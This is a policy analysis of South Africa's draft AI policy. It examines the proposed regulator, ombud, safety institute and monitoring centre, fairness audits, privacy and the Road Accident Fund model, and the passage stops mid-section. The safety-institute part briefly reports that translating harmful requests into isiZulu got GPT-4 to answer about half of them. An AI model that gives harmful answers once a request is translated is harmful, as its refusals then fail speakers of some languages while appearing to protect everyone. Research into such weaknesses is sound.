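### The example of the .za Domain Name Authority

Parliament can give powers to a non-profit company, and it has already done so in the communications minister's portfolio. The *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, 2002* created the .za Domain Name Authority, which is responsible for internet addresses ending in .za. Section 59 establishes the authority, and section 60 required the minister to incorporate it within 12 months as a section 21 company, as non-profit companies were then called.

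Under section 64 of the Act, nobody may run a second-level domain, such as co.za, without a licence from the authority. This is the authority's main power, and a company that the minister had merely registered with the same name and purpose would not have it.

The Act also answers most of the questions that the department left open for the Ethics Board:

- **Appointments.** The minister appoints an independent panel of five people, which considers public nominations and recommends nine directors. The minister can ask for new names if the list does not represent the required groups, but does not simply pick the board.
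- **Money.** The authority can earn its own income and receive money from Parliament. The minister approves its budget with the finance minister's agreement, and it may not spend more than the approved total.
- **Rules.** It can make regulations, but only with the minister's approval. It must also take account of the minister's policy directives when it carries out its main functions.
- **Reporting.** It reports to the minister every year, and the minister must table the report in Parliament.

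If the state provides the authority's start-up capital, the finance minister can also apply the Public Finance Management Act to the authority until it can support itself. A company can therefore move between the two kinds of financial control that the department presented as alternatives.

The domain authority is a good precedent for the Ethics Board's legal form, but a weaker one for its work. The authority licenses a particular technical activity, and an Act can state fairly clearly who needs a licence, whereas "ethical governance" is much vaguer. Before the Board could punish anyone, Parliament would have had to define the duties and penalties, give the Board access to company records and provide for appeals. Being a company would not have freed the Board from public law. In *AAA Investments* (2006), the Constitutional Court held that a non-profit company with a regulatory role under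 a minister's notice was exercising public power and had to stay within the law.

### What earlier advisers wanted

The idea of a national coordinating body predates the draft. President Cyril Ramaphosa chaired the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (a broad term for AI, robotics, biotechnology and related technologies). Its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) proposed a council to coordinate work across government, business, labour and universities. The council would have worked with the departments responsible for implementation and tried to reduce duplication. It was to sit in the Presidency, according to IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa*.

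That council resembles the 2026 Commission but would have had a stronger position, because an office in the Presidency can take a dispute between two ministers to the President's staff. The department instead proposed a separate office whose form depended on its relationship with one ministry. Section 4.6 does not mention the earlier council or explain the change.

The presidential commission also wanted the government to revive existing institutions and possibly merge teams and budgets. A list of seven new bodies is hard to reconcile with that aim, although the housing clause could have partly met it.

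A second advisory group, the National Advisory Council on Innovation, worked under a different minister. The Department of Science, Technology and Innovation's *Call for nomination of candidates to serve on the Council* describes this statutory body's task as advising the department's minister and, through the minister, Cabinet. The International Science Council (2025) reported that the innovation council had begun an initiative, led by the CSIR, to develop recommendations for a national AI strategy because South Africa had no comprehensive strategy with goals and investments. Recommending a national strategy is not the same as asking for a new institution to run it.

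By then, the communications department had published its 2024 policy framework. Two parts of government, under different ministers, were working on national AI plans at about the same time. Section 4.5 of the draft gives the science department and the CSIR research roles but does not mention the innovation council.

### Whether South Africa needed the Commission

These parallel efforts are the best evidence for a coordinating office. The communications department acknowledged that the policy's measures fell under the mandates of many departments and entities. The department cannot order the health department to change how hospitals buy software, or the education department to change the curriculum. A central office could at least have tracked who was doing what and noticed when two teams were writing the same plan. It could also have employed a few specialists for departments that could not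 afford their own. Michalsons made the related argument that someone must be accountable for carrying out the policy's promises.

However, the proposed Commission would have had little power to fix the problem. If the health minister had rejected its advice, it could only have reported the disagreement, and the President or Cabinet would have had to settle it. Cabinet already had clusters for bringing departments together. Michalsons also noted critics' concern that many bodies would stretch the country's limited AI skills.

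The case for coordination is strong, but it supports a small unit in the Presidency better than a new company. Such a unit would need no Act, and its staff could start work while lawyers were still drafting any powers for the Ethics Board. Public service law also allows a "government component", an option that section 4.6 omits. It would be more separate than a unit in the Presidency, with its own head, but would remain part of the public service, like the Government Printing Works. The main drawback of a unit in the Presidency is that a new president could easily close it.

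## The AI Regulatory Authority and the AI Ombudsperson

The AI Regulatory Authority would have needed an Act of Parliament to inspect AI systems belonging to banks, hospitals and other organisations, whereas the National AI Commission could have coordinated policy without one. The AI Ombudsperson would have heard complaints from people affected by the decisions of those AI systems.

### The Authority's tasks

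Under section 4.6(c) of the draft policy, the Authority would have monitored compliance, audited AI systems and issued certifications. An audit examines how a system behaves, often after an organisation has started using it. A certificate confirms that a system met a standard when tested. The Authority would also have audited systems for fairness and carried out gender and human rights impact assessments.

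The impact assessments alone could have taken up all of the Authority's time. In section 9.4.1, the department wanted to make them mandatory for "all AI systems, particularly in high-risk domains", which, taken literally, includes spam filters and phone autocorrect. Under section 4.6(c), the Authority would have carried out the assessments itself, which no regulator could do for every AI system in the country. It would be more practical for companies to assess their own systems and for the Authority to check the riskiest ones. The department proposed something similar for ICASA, which was to require assessments from its licensees.

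Section 4.6(c) mentions no power to demand records, suspend a system or fine its owner. The Authority would have needed at least one of these powers if it found a bank's model unfair and the bank disagreed.

The department kept some of the Authority's work for itself. Section 4.5(a) made it responsible for overseeing compliance and for "the regulation of AI". The department also aimed to increase the use of AI, so it had a reason to be lenient with a popular system that failed an audit. A separate Authority could have avoided this problem, but only if the department had left individual cases to it.

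The "AI Regulatory Council" in section 4.7 is probably the Authority, because the sentence that mentions it lists the Council second among the bodies and monitoring compliance second among the tasks. It could also be the Authority's governing board, since ICASA is an authority run by a council.

### Which rules it would have enforced

The Authority was meant to monitor compliance, but at first it would have had only existing laws to work with, and other regulators already enforce those. The draft contains many duties, such as requiring every organisation that uses AI to name an official or entity accountable for it and requiring critical systems to have "safety brakes", but a policy cannot bind a company.

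The department planned to write the missing rules in stages. It would first publish draft requirements for "unacceptable risks", then implement requirements for high-risk AI in 2026/27, and later address medium and low risks. Because it would begin designing the new institutions only in 2026/27, the high-risk rules might have taken effect before the Authority existed.

Webber Wentzel thought a single AI Act was unlikely in the near future and told companies to expect similar but not identical duties in different sectors. The Authority might therefore have had to enforce one set of rules for banks and another for hospitals, alongside the regulators that already supervise them.

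Fairness shows how much detail such rules need. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and its model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Three of the approved men and two of the approved women later default, which is 5 per cent of those approved in each group. An auditor will find a large gap between men and women if she compares approval rates, but none if she compares default rates. Both are common measures of fairness, and a model generally cannot satisfy every such measure at once when groups differ in how often they repay.

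A lender has to favour people who are likely to repay, and in section 9.4.2.1 the department accepted that some biases are legitimate. But it gave no test for identifying them and no measure of fairness for the Authority to use, so two competent auditors could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Risk levels

In section 7.3, the department promised to classify AI systems by their potential for harm, drawing "some inspiration" from the European Union's AI Act. That Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict duties for listed high-risk uses. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It leaves most remaining systems alone. The high-risk list includes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, so a bank can look up its model's category.

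The draft's explanatory note mentions unacceptable, high, medium and low risks but defines none of them. The department did not state whether it would ban uses with unacceptable risks. Examples of high-risk AI are spread across several sections. Section 7.1 names credit scoring, law enforcement and health care. Section 9.4.1.1 adds systems that control critical infrastructure and "consumer decision-making systems", which could include both mortgage models and an online shop's recommendations. Sections 8.3 and 9.4.2.1 refer to "high-stakes" AI, which may or may not mean the same as high-risk AI.

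General-purpose models are harder to classify because their risk depends partly on how people use them. The same model can help a doctor with a diagnosis and write a birthday poem. The department recognised that highly capable models might need their own thresholds but did not suggest any. Webber Wentzel expected comments that concretely defined high-risk uses to have more influence than general objections, so companies might have written much of the list of high-risk uses that would govern them.

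### The regulatory options

Section 5 describes four broad approaches to regulation and gives the drawbacks of each:

- An ethics-first approach would impose strict safeguards, such as checklists at every stage of development. It could raise costs and slow innovation.
- Flexible regulation would let companies test products under supervision and change the rules as regulators learned more. Regulators might miss harms, and standards might differ between sectors.
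- An economic approach would favour uses of AI that raise productivity, in mining and agriculture for example. Without enough oversight it could cost jobs and widen inequality.
- Alignment with global standards could attract investment, but those standards might not suit local needs.

The department recommended combining all four approaches in a mix that depended on each sector's needs, but the first two conflict when a company wants to launch a new system. An ethics-first regulator would ask a bank to show that its lending model was fair before using it on anyone, while a flexible regulator might allow a trial on a few thousand customers first. The Authority would have needed a rule for choosing between them, and the department did not provide one.

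At the end of section 5, the department mentioned three more approaches: principles-based regulation, which sets broad aims instead of detailed rules; "guardrails", which set limits on how organisations may use AI; and "Just AI", which aims to reduce inequality through fairer access to the technology. It said these should be considered only after "clarity on the best policy and strategy approaches", but in section 9.4.1.1 it advocated all three, calling each an "option".

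Another option in the same section is sector-specific legislation that would cover applications of AI first, then the underlying models and infrastructure. This is the most useful option because a law on lending decisions, for example, would apply to a bank whether it had built its model or bought it from a foreign supplier.

### Certification, audits and licences

Section 4.6(c) makes the Authority responsible for certification. But in section 9.4.2.1, the department called for "an independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes AI and give the public access to audits. This body could be the Authority, which the department described as an oversight institution in section 7.1. It could also be an eighth new body, because the department wrote that the government should "create" it and did not mention the Authority there. Deneys included the Authority and the oversight body in its summary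 of the draft without linking them.

The difference matters because a body that certifies a system has a reason not to find fault with it later. If the Authority certified a bank's model in March and an audit in October found the model unfair, the Authority would have to admit that its test had missed the problem. If companies paid for their certificates, the Authority would also have a financial reason to keep issuing them.

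Aviation regulators also face this conflict. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days after China's regulator and one day after the European Union's. The FAA said it was waiting for evidence, which may be true, but it had also approved the aircraft. A separate US agency investigates air accidents, so the FAA does not have the final word on its own work.

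The European AI Act divides the work differently. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the company checks its own system against the legal requirements. Where the Act requires outside certification, independent organisations do it. A public authority approves those organisations but may not do certification work itself. Market surveillance authorities check systems already in use.

South Africa has separated such roles before. Until 2008, the South African Bureau of Standards both sold certification and enforced compulsory safety standards. Parliament then gave enforcement to a new National Regulator for Compulsory Specifications. The split was partial, because the new regulator still approves some products before they go on sale and later inspects them in shops.

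Outside certifiers can also fail. A French breast implant manufacturer paid a German company, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its quality system, and TÜV Rheinland did so while the manufacturer was secretly using industrial silicone. South Africa also has few people who can test AI systems, and dividing them between two bodies could leave both short-staffed. The best arrangement would probably be for the Authority to approve outside certifiers and do the later audits itself, because it would then be checking someone else's work.

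AI systems are also hard to certify because they can change often. A bank, for example, may retrain its model on new data every few months. In section 8.3, the department wanted "periodic" certification but did not specify an interval or how large a change would require a new certificate. It also wanted to incorporate ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A bank could meet that standard and still have an unfair lending model, because the standard covers the bank's procedures and does not test whether each model's decisions are fair.

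Section 9.6.2.1 lists "a clear licensing requirement (with standards bodies)" as an option for high-risk AI. Licensing would have gone further than certification, because using an unlicensed system would be unlawful even if it worked perfectly. The department did not specify who would grant or withdraw the licences. Licensing might suit software that controls a power station, where one failure could harm thousands of people. It suits credit scoring less well, because banks adjust their models often and the state would have to approve each significant change.

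### What the Ombudsperson was to offer

An ombud investigates complaints, usually free of charge, so people do not need to go to court. Section 4.6(d), a single sentence, would have allowed affected people "to challenge AI-driven decisions and to receive redress". The department did not define "AI-driven", so the phrase could include decisions that a bank employee had approved on a computer's advice. POPIA's rule on solely automated decisions may not cover these. If the ombud could have heard complaints that POPIA does not cover, that would have been the office's most valuable feature.

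The department did not specify whether the Ombudsperson's rulings would be binding or advisory, and it set no time limits, remedies or route of appeal. The National Financial Ombud Scheme (NFO), which handles complaints about banks, other lenders and insurers, and the Public Protector, which investigates the state, are existing examples of how such an office can work.

| | National Financial Ombud Scheme | Public Protector |
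|---|---|---|
| Are its decisions binding? | Yes, for financial institutions that have agreed to its rules | Yes, unless a court sets the decision aside |
| What are the time limits? | The institution has 15 or 21 working days to answer a complaint, and six months to comply with a ruling | People should normally complain within two years of the event |
| What remedies are there? | Redress for losses or inconvenience, on banking claims of up to R5 million | "Appropriate remedial action", such as telling a department to take a decision again |
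| Is there an appeal? | Yes, with permission, to three retired judges | No, but the High Court can review the decision |

The law firm ENS's *Dispute Resolution Procedures At The National Financial Ombud* (2024) describes how the National Financial Ombud (NFO) handles a complaint against a bank. The bank has 15 working days to reply if the customer has already complained to it, or 21 if not. The customer can then comment on the bank's reply. The NFO may recommend a solution, followed by a provisional ruling and a final one if either side is unhappy. Either side then has 30 days to ask for permission to appeal.

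The NFO is a non-profit company. Koekemoer explains in *The New National Financial Ombud Scheme* that its rules bind financial institutions by contract and are not legislation. If an institution ignores a ruling, the NFO can report it to regulators and publish the fact, after giving the institution ten days to object. Koekemoer also criticises the rules for omitting time frames for many steps.

The National Financial Ombud Scheme (NFO) says it returned R442.9 million to consumers in its second year and has upheld 62 per cent of complaints against credit companies. These figures cover far more than AI, but they show that an ombud can get results without being a court. The AI Ombudsperson could not simply have copied the NFO's contracts, because its complaints would have come from every industry. It would have needed an Act to bind employers, landlords and online platforms.

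The Public Protector's powers come from the Constitution. In a 2016 case about public money spent on President Jacob Zuma's home at Nkandla, the Constitutional Court held that the Public Protector's remedial action is binding unless a court sets it aside. Someone who loses a social grant because of faulty government software can already complain to the Public Protector. The department did not explain whether the Ombudsperson would take over such cases.

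The AI Ombudsperson would have been most useful to people who have no other ombud. A job applicant rejected by hiring software can bring a discrimination claim under employment law, but has no ombud to check whether the software misread their CV. The Ombudsperson would also have needed deadlines suited to AI, because if a company replaces its model before an investigator arrives, nobody may be able to reproduce the original decision. The company would therefore have had to keep the old model and the applicant's data until the case was over.

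### A refused loan under the law in force

Suppose a woman applies for an R80,000 loan, and the bank's scoring system refuses her without any employee looking at the application. A credit bureau has wrongly listed an old account of hers as unpaid. The scoring system also treats a gap in her employment as a sign of risk, although she was on maternity leave.

She has no general right to the loan. Section 60 of acts.co.za's *National Credit Act, 2005* (2005) allows a bank to refuse on reasonable commercial grounds consistent with its usual practices. Neither this Act nor POPIA expressly requires the refusal letter to mention that a computer made the decision. She has to ask for the main reason in writing. Because the decision was solely automated, she can also ask how the scoring works and make representations to the bank.

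The bank's answer would probably mention the unpaid account, since it is the simpler of the two problems. The maternity leave is harder for her to discover, because the bank may give only the main reason, and a general account of how the scoring works might not mention employment gaps. If the bank does not resolve her complaint, she can try several bodies:

| Body | What she could complain about | What she could get |
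|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The wrong entry | A correction, after an investigation of up to 20 working days |
| National Financial Ombud Scheme | An error by the bank or the bureau, or a failure by the bank to follow its own rules | A ruling, but probably not the loan |
| Information Regulator | No proper explanation or chance to respond | An enforcement notice against the bank |
| National Credit Regulator | Discriminatory scoring | A referral to the equality court |
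| Human Rights Commission | Discrimination | An investigation, or help with a court case |
| Equality court | Discrimination | Damages, a fair chance at the loan, or an audit of the bank's practices |

The 20-day period for the bureau comes from the National Financial Ombud Scheme's *FAQs*, which also explain that a complaint to the NFO pauses the legal time limit for suing. The NFO can do less about the refusal itself. The National Financial Ombud Scheme's *Why Am I Here?*, a page from the former banking ombud, places the granting of credit outside its jurisdiction unless there was maladministration. Relying on a false record might count as maladministration, but using a model that consistently applies a harsh rule might not. New Zealand's banking ombud can go further and consider whether a bank gave a declined application proper attention and complied with human rights law, according to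 the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *BOS Operational Guidelines* (2025).

Her strongest claim is probably discrimination. Section 61 of the National Credit Act, also on acts.co.za, lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but the models may not sort people by risk on a ground on which the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination, such as race, sex or pregnancy. Her bank's model uses employment gaps, which are not on the constitutional list, but the section also prohibits indirect discrimination. She could argue that the model penalises women for having children, and the bank could reply that gaps in income predict missed payments. The equality court would have to decide whether that made the difference in treatment fair.

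She can go straight to the equality court or complain to the National Credit Regulator, which must refer the case there if it appears valid. Asking the bank for reasons can help her case, because a court may infer discrimination if the bank ignores the request without good cause and knew or should have known that the applicant was "historically disadvantaged". The Act uses this term for people who suffered racial discrimination before democracy, so not every woman could rely on this inference.

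These rights are already fairly strong, but using them takes persistence. She has to ask the right questions and pick the right body, and she needs evidence for the discrimination claim about a model that only the bank can examine.

### The same loan under the draft

Under the draft, the bank would have had to tell her in plain language that an AI system had affected her. This would have been an improvement, because she would have known from the start to ask about the scoring. But the department described the duty in two ways. Section 7.2 refers to "automated decisions", while section 9.6.2.1 covers any case in which AI systems "impact" someone. If an employee had approved the refusal, the bank might have argued that only section 9.6.2.1 applied.

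She would then be entitled to a "sufficiently explainable" result. Section 7.1 puts this duty on both the developer and the organisation using the system, but section 9.6.2.1 mentions only developers. If the bank had bought its model, it could send her to a supplier with which she had no contract. The draft would also let her deal with a person "where feasible", but the department did not specify who would judge feasibility. Deneys advised financial firms to plan for robust human review of credit decisions.

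Public audits would have helped her most. If one had shown that the model rejected an unusual number of women with employment gaps, she could have taken it to the equality court. Today she would have to persuade the bank to release that information or ask a court to order it.

The Ombudsperson would be an addition to the bodies she can already approach. Section 9.6.2.1 mentions "appropriate fora" for challenging decisions but does not name them. On the main questions in her case, several institutions could have claimed a say:

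| Question | Who might have decided it |
|---|---|
| Was the bank's explanation good enough? | The Ombudsperson, the Authority or the Information Regulator |
| Was the model unfair to women? | The Authority, the Ethics Board, the Human Rights Commission or the equality court |
| Should the model have had a certificate? | The Authority or the independent oversight body |
| Should the bank reconsider her application? | The Ombudsperson or the equality court |
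| Should the bank stop using the model? | The Authority, the Information Regulator or the equality court |

The department did not settle whether the Authority or the Ombudsperson would act first, or what would happen if they disagreed. Suppose the Authority had certified a bank's model as fair and the Ombudsperson then upheld a complaint about it. The draft does not indicate whether the bank could use the certificate as a defence. An Act could have made the certificate useful evidence without letting it defeat an individual complaint, since a model can be fair on average and still be wrong about one person.

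The "redress" could have meant an apology, a new decision by a person, money or the loan itself. The Ombudsperson should probably not have been able to order the loan, because the bank carries the risk if the applicant cannot repay. An order to correct her record and have a person reconsider the application would fix the mistake without forcing the bank to lend. She might have turned to the proposed compensation fund if liability was hard to determine, but here the bank made the decision and is the obvious body to hold responsible.

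Reconsidering her application would not change how the model treats the next woman who has taken maternity leave. The NFO's rules require it to tell the financial regulators about problems that affect customers in general. The department proposed no such link between the Ombudsperson and the Authority, so the Ombudsperson could have settled hundreds of similar complaints one at a time without the Authority auditing the model.

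## The National AI Safety Institute and the monitoring centre

An AI safety institute is a research body, usually part of a government, that studies what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. Its staff test models, develop better tests and publish guidance, but usually can't fine a company or ban a model. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed one for South Africa, in addition to the Authority that would audit AI systems. It also proposed a monitoring centre with a quite different job.

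### How safety institutes work

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI's risks to national security and public safety. It also works on safeguards and briefs policymakers.

If its researchers wanted to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a bank's computers, they would first decide exactly what they wanted to learn and choose tasks that would show it, such as finding a way into a practice network. They would then try to get the best performance they could from the model, for example by giving it software tools, because a criminal would do the same. Evaluators call this "capability elicitation". They would also record their settings and scoring rules so that others could compare results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines guidance on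 these steps, which it agreed with its counterparts abroad.

Good tests can require a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that tests run with less computing power can underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails to break into the practice network with little computing power might succeed with more.

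The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. At R22 to the pound, that is about R1.45 billion, or ten times the Information Regulator's budget. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

The UK institute's access to models would be harder for a new institute in Pretoria to copy. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that received Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

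### What the department proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies described the National AI Safety Institute in two short sentences in section 4.6(f). The institute would work with similar bodies abroad on "advancing the science of AI safety" and would write, update and distribute guidelines.

Section 9.3.1.1 adds "playbooks" to the guidelines. The department did not define the term, but it mentioned playbooks elsewhere alongside "crisis response protocols", so they are probably instructions for emergencies. They might cover, for example, what a hospital should do if its diagnostic software started giving wrong results. Under sections 7.3 and 9.3.1, the institute would also develop standards, which could have given it more influence because a regulator can make a standard a condition of certification.

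The department did not say that the institute would test models. Advancing the science of AI safety could include testing, but it could also mean publishing papers about tests done by others. Section 5.2 suggests "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and section 9.3.1.1 calls for research into risks specific to South Africa and the rest of Africa. Both tasks would suit a safety institute, but the department did not assign either to it.

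The proposal also does not specify the institute's staff numbers, computing power or access to models. Section 9.1.2.1 contains general plans for supercomputers and national data centres, with priority for education and innovation. Safety testing is not among the priorities, so the institute might have had to compete with universities and startups for computing time.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared national strategies from 13 countries and concluded that the strategies' language on safety probably exceeds what institutions can deliver. They rated South Africa "medium" on safety and called its framework "substantive". The second rating was based partly on institutional detail, but 12 of the 13 countries received it, so it is a poor guide to whether any particular institution was ready to open.

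An institute that only researched and advised could have started without an Act, as a unit of the CSIR, which already runs the national Centre for High Performance Computing. Keeping it separate from the Authority might have made companies more willing to discuss flaws, because the researchers could not punish them. But if a company then refused to fix a flaw, the researchers would have needed to involve a regulator, and the department did not describe how they would do so.

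### The international network

The "similar international bodies" already had a network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on measurement and evaluation, with the UK as coordinator.

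The AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Kenya is the only African member.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although Kenya was already taking part in the international network of AI safety institutes through its special envoy for technology. Kenya's membership suggests that South Africa might not need an institute before trying to join.

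Some of the network's work would be useful to South Africa even without membership. The French member has published advice for evaluators with little money. It recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with simple tests. Singapore's institute has written about testing complete systems instead of only the models inside them. A clinic's chatbot, for example, may combine a foreign model with local instructions and a database of medicines, and a mistake could come from any of these.

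Outsiders have less say in how the methods develop, however. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) stated that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Other members presumably have interests of their own, and few have much reason to prioritise isiZulu or Sesotho.

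### What African researchers had proposed

Segun and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Cape Town and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, wanted one institute for the whole continent. It would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and help governments manage them. It would also secure advanced computing power, because Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and the shortage makes it hard for African groups to evaluate the most capable models. The department's proposal came eight months later and did not address this shortage.

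Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) also argued for African safety institutions. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) suggested that the Africa AI Council start with a temporary working group to advise on safety and set up a permanent regional task force. A regional body would let governments share the cost of computers and scarce specialists, but many governments would have to agree on its funding and location. A national institute could start sooner and later become part of a regional one. The department did not explain why it preferred a national institute.

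South Africa also had researchers working on AI safety before the department published its draft. In September 2025, UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports that the hub aims to study the effects of advanced AI and test ways of reducing the risks, which is close to what a safety institute does.

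According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), the hub belongs to a research network supported by Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's foreign ministry. State funding could have made the hub less dependent on foreign donors and might have cost less than setting up a new institution. Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab has also worked with AI Safety South Africa, which trains research fellows with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind.

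A small institute could have been most useful in testing AI models in African languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into isiZulu, and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of them. It refused almost all of the same requests in English. Newer models may do better, but someone has to test each one. Segun and colleagues proposed standard tests in more than 25 African languages as part of a system for detecting deepfakes and disinformation. Much of this work would not require a company's permission or early access, because researchers can pay to use commercial models and download others.

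### What the monitoring centre was for

The Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre would have used AI to monitor public services. Its purpose, under section 4.6(g), was to increase the efficiency of "all service delivery (and related) touchpoints in each sector of government and society". A touchpoint is anywhere people deal with a service, such as a clinic, a call centre or the counter where they apply for an identity document.

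Press reports counted the monitoring centre among the bodies that would oversee AI, although it would have been a large government AI system that needed oversight from the other bodies. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026) included it in a list of new entities, and Tech Labari wrote of seven new institutions' worth of oversight. The mistake is understandable, because the department introduced the list in section 4.6 as entities "for regulation of AI".

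The department also called two bodies a nerve-centre. It used the term for the monitoring centre in section 4.6(g), but wrote in section 9.4.1.1 that the Commission "should be the nerve-centre of the various national AI implementation measures". The Commission would have tracked the progress of AI policy, while the monitoring centre would have tracked queues and delays. The two could have shared information, but the department did not connect them.

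There is a reasonable case for monitoring services more closely. If one office takes three times as long as the others to issue identity documents, a central team could notice and send help. It could also use past demand to predict which clinics will run short of a medicine. In section 9.6.3, the department wanted government AI to follow Batho Pele ("people first"), the public service's principles for treating citizens well. It also planned to pilot systems before wider use and let communities comment on the results.

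The government already does some of this monitoring. The Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation, which works with the Presidency, checks conditions at places such as clinics and police stations. Clinic staff also report medicine levels to the health department through the phone-based Stock Visibility System. The communications department did not mention either, so it is unclear what a new centre would have added.

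Better information would not always have led to better services. A municipality may know where a water pipe is leaking and still have no money to repair it. Monitoring can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If the centre judged clinics by waiting times, for example, nurses might rush patients who needed longer appointments.

### The cross-system data mechanism

Section 8 of the draft, on measuring the policy's results, includes an "AI cross-system intelligence integration mechanism". The mechanism would combine data from different sources to provide "a complete security and activity view" (section 8.1) and consolidate data from various sectors to improve decisions "in real-time" (section 8.2(e)).

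The department did not say whose activity it meant. The wording resembles descriptions of cybersecurity software, which combines records from many computers so that staff can spot an attack. If the department meant something similar, the mechanism might have monitored government networks and collected relatively little about the public. But the phrase could also cover the activities of people who use public services. Neither meaning has much to do with measuring whether an AI policy works, which mostly requires totals, such as the number of firms using AI.

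The department did not link the mechanism to the monitoring centre, but the two would have fitted together. The centre needed data from every sector, and the mechanism would have collected it. How much this would have threatened privacy depends on the service:

| Use | Data needed | Would it have to identify people? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting medicine shortages | Stock levels and past demand | No |
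| Finding slow offices | Arrival and service times | No |
| Smart traffic management* | Vehicle counts and speeds | No, unless it tracks number plates |
| Predictive diagnosis* | Patients' medical records | Usually |
| Personalised learning* | Each pupil's answers and marks | Yes |

\* A pilot that the department proposed in section 9.6.3.1.

The risk grows when officials join records. A clinic knows that a woman collects HIV medicine, a school knows where her child is during the day, and a traffic camera may record her car. Each organisation may have a good reason to hold its own records, but an official who could see them all would know a great deal about her life. A dishonest official could sell that information, and a hacker would need to break into only one system to steal it.

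The department made several promises that would limit such a system. Section 1.3 lists privacy among the constitutional rights that AI must not violate, and section 9.3.2.1 calls for privacy impact assessments and "data minimisation", or collecting only what is necessary. The draft also endorses "purpose limitation", under which an organisation should not collect information for one purpose and use it for an unrelated one. A "complete" view of activity is difficult to reconcile with these principles. The department did not explain which officials would have access, how long they could keep the data or whether people could find out what it showed about them.

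POPIA would have provided some protection. Under section 57, an organisation generally needs the Information Regulator's prior authorisation to use identity numbers for a new purpose and link its records with another organisation's. But POPIA's exclusion for police work also covers some national security work, and the department described the mechanism partly in terms of security. Section 9.6.3 of the draft policy includes national security among the areas for pilots, although the list in section 9.6.3.1 leaves it out.

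If the mechanism had monitored the public, the department would probably have needed Parliament to authorise it. In 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled in a case brought by the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism that the state's bulk interception of communications was unlawful because no law authorised it. Combining existing government records differs from intercepting phone calls, but it can also reveal private behaviour on a large scale.

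A more limited monitoring centre could have avoided most of these problems. Clinics and offices could have sent it daily totals without names or identity numbers, which would have been enough to find long queues and empty shelves. For services that need personal records, such as diagnosis, hospitals could have kept the records and run the software themselves.

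## How the Road Accident Fund works and what it owes

The communications department modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which pays people injured by bad driving in place of the driver who caused the harm. The *Road Accident Fund Act, 1996* sets out where the Road Accident Fund's money comes from, which claims it must pay and how much it can pay.

### The fuel levy

Motorists finance the fund through a fuel levy. In August 2026 the deputy transport minister, Mkhuleko Hlengwa, put the levy at about R2.27 a litre, according to Moonstone's *RAF moves to curb default judgments as legal reforms gather pace*. The money passes through the government's main account, but section 5 of the Act reserves it for the fund, so Parliament does not vote on it every year. The fund can also borrow.

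The levy depends only on how much fuel a driver buys, whereas an insurer charges a driver more after a few crashes. So a careful taxi driver pays far more than a reckless driver who drives once a week. The advantage is that victims can claim from the Fund even if the driver has no money or insurance.

### Who can claim and what they must prove

Section 17 covers injuries and deaths caused by driving anywhere in South Africa, including on private land. Pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and drivers can claim, and so can the dependants of someone who died. The fund pays for medical treatment, lost earnings, dependants' lost support, and basic funeral costs. For serious injuries it also pays general damages, which compensate for pain, disability and disfigurement. It does not pay for damaged cars, or for the shock of witnessing or hearing about someone else's accident.

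The Act requires a claimant to prove that a driver was at fault, although popular summaries differ on this. Under section 17(1), the fund pays only if the harm is due to "the negligence or other wrongful act" of the driver, the owner or the owner's employee at work. A driver who falls asleep and hits a tree therefore gets nothing, but his passenger can claim because he was negligent towards her.

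The confusion may arise because the claimant deals with the fund and the driver usually pays nothing, so the scheme looks like no-fault insurance. Passengers also have little to prove. If two cars collide, a blameless passenger can recover all her damages by proving that either driver was even slightly negligent.

### How much the fund pays

The rules depend on the type of loss:

- Lost earnings and lost support have an annual limit, which the fund adjusts every quarter for inflation. At the end of July 2019 it was R286,125, so someone who had earned R1 million a year could recover less than a third of that income.
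- The fund can promise to pay future medical bills as they arise, so nobody has to guess today what an operation will cost in ten years.
- For future lost earnings, the claimant and the fund can agree on instalments or a lump sum.
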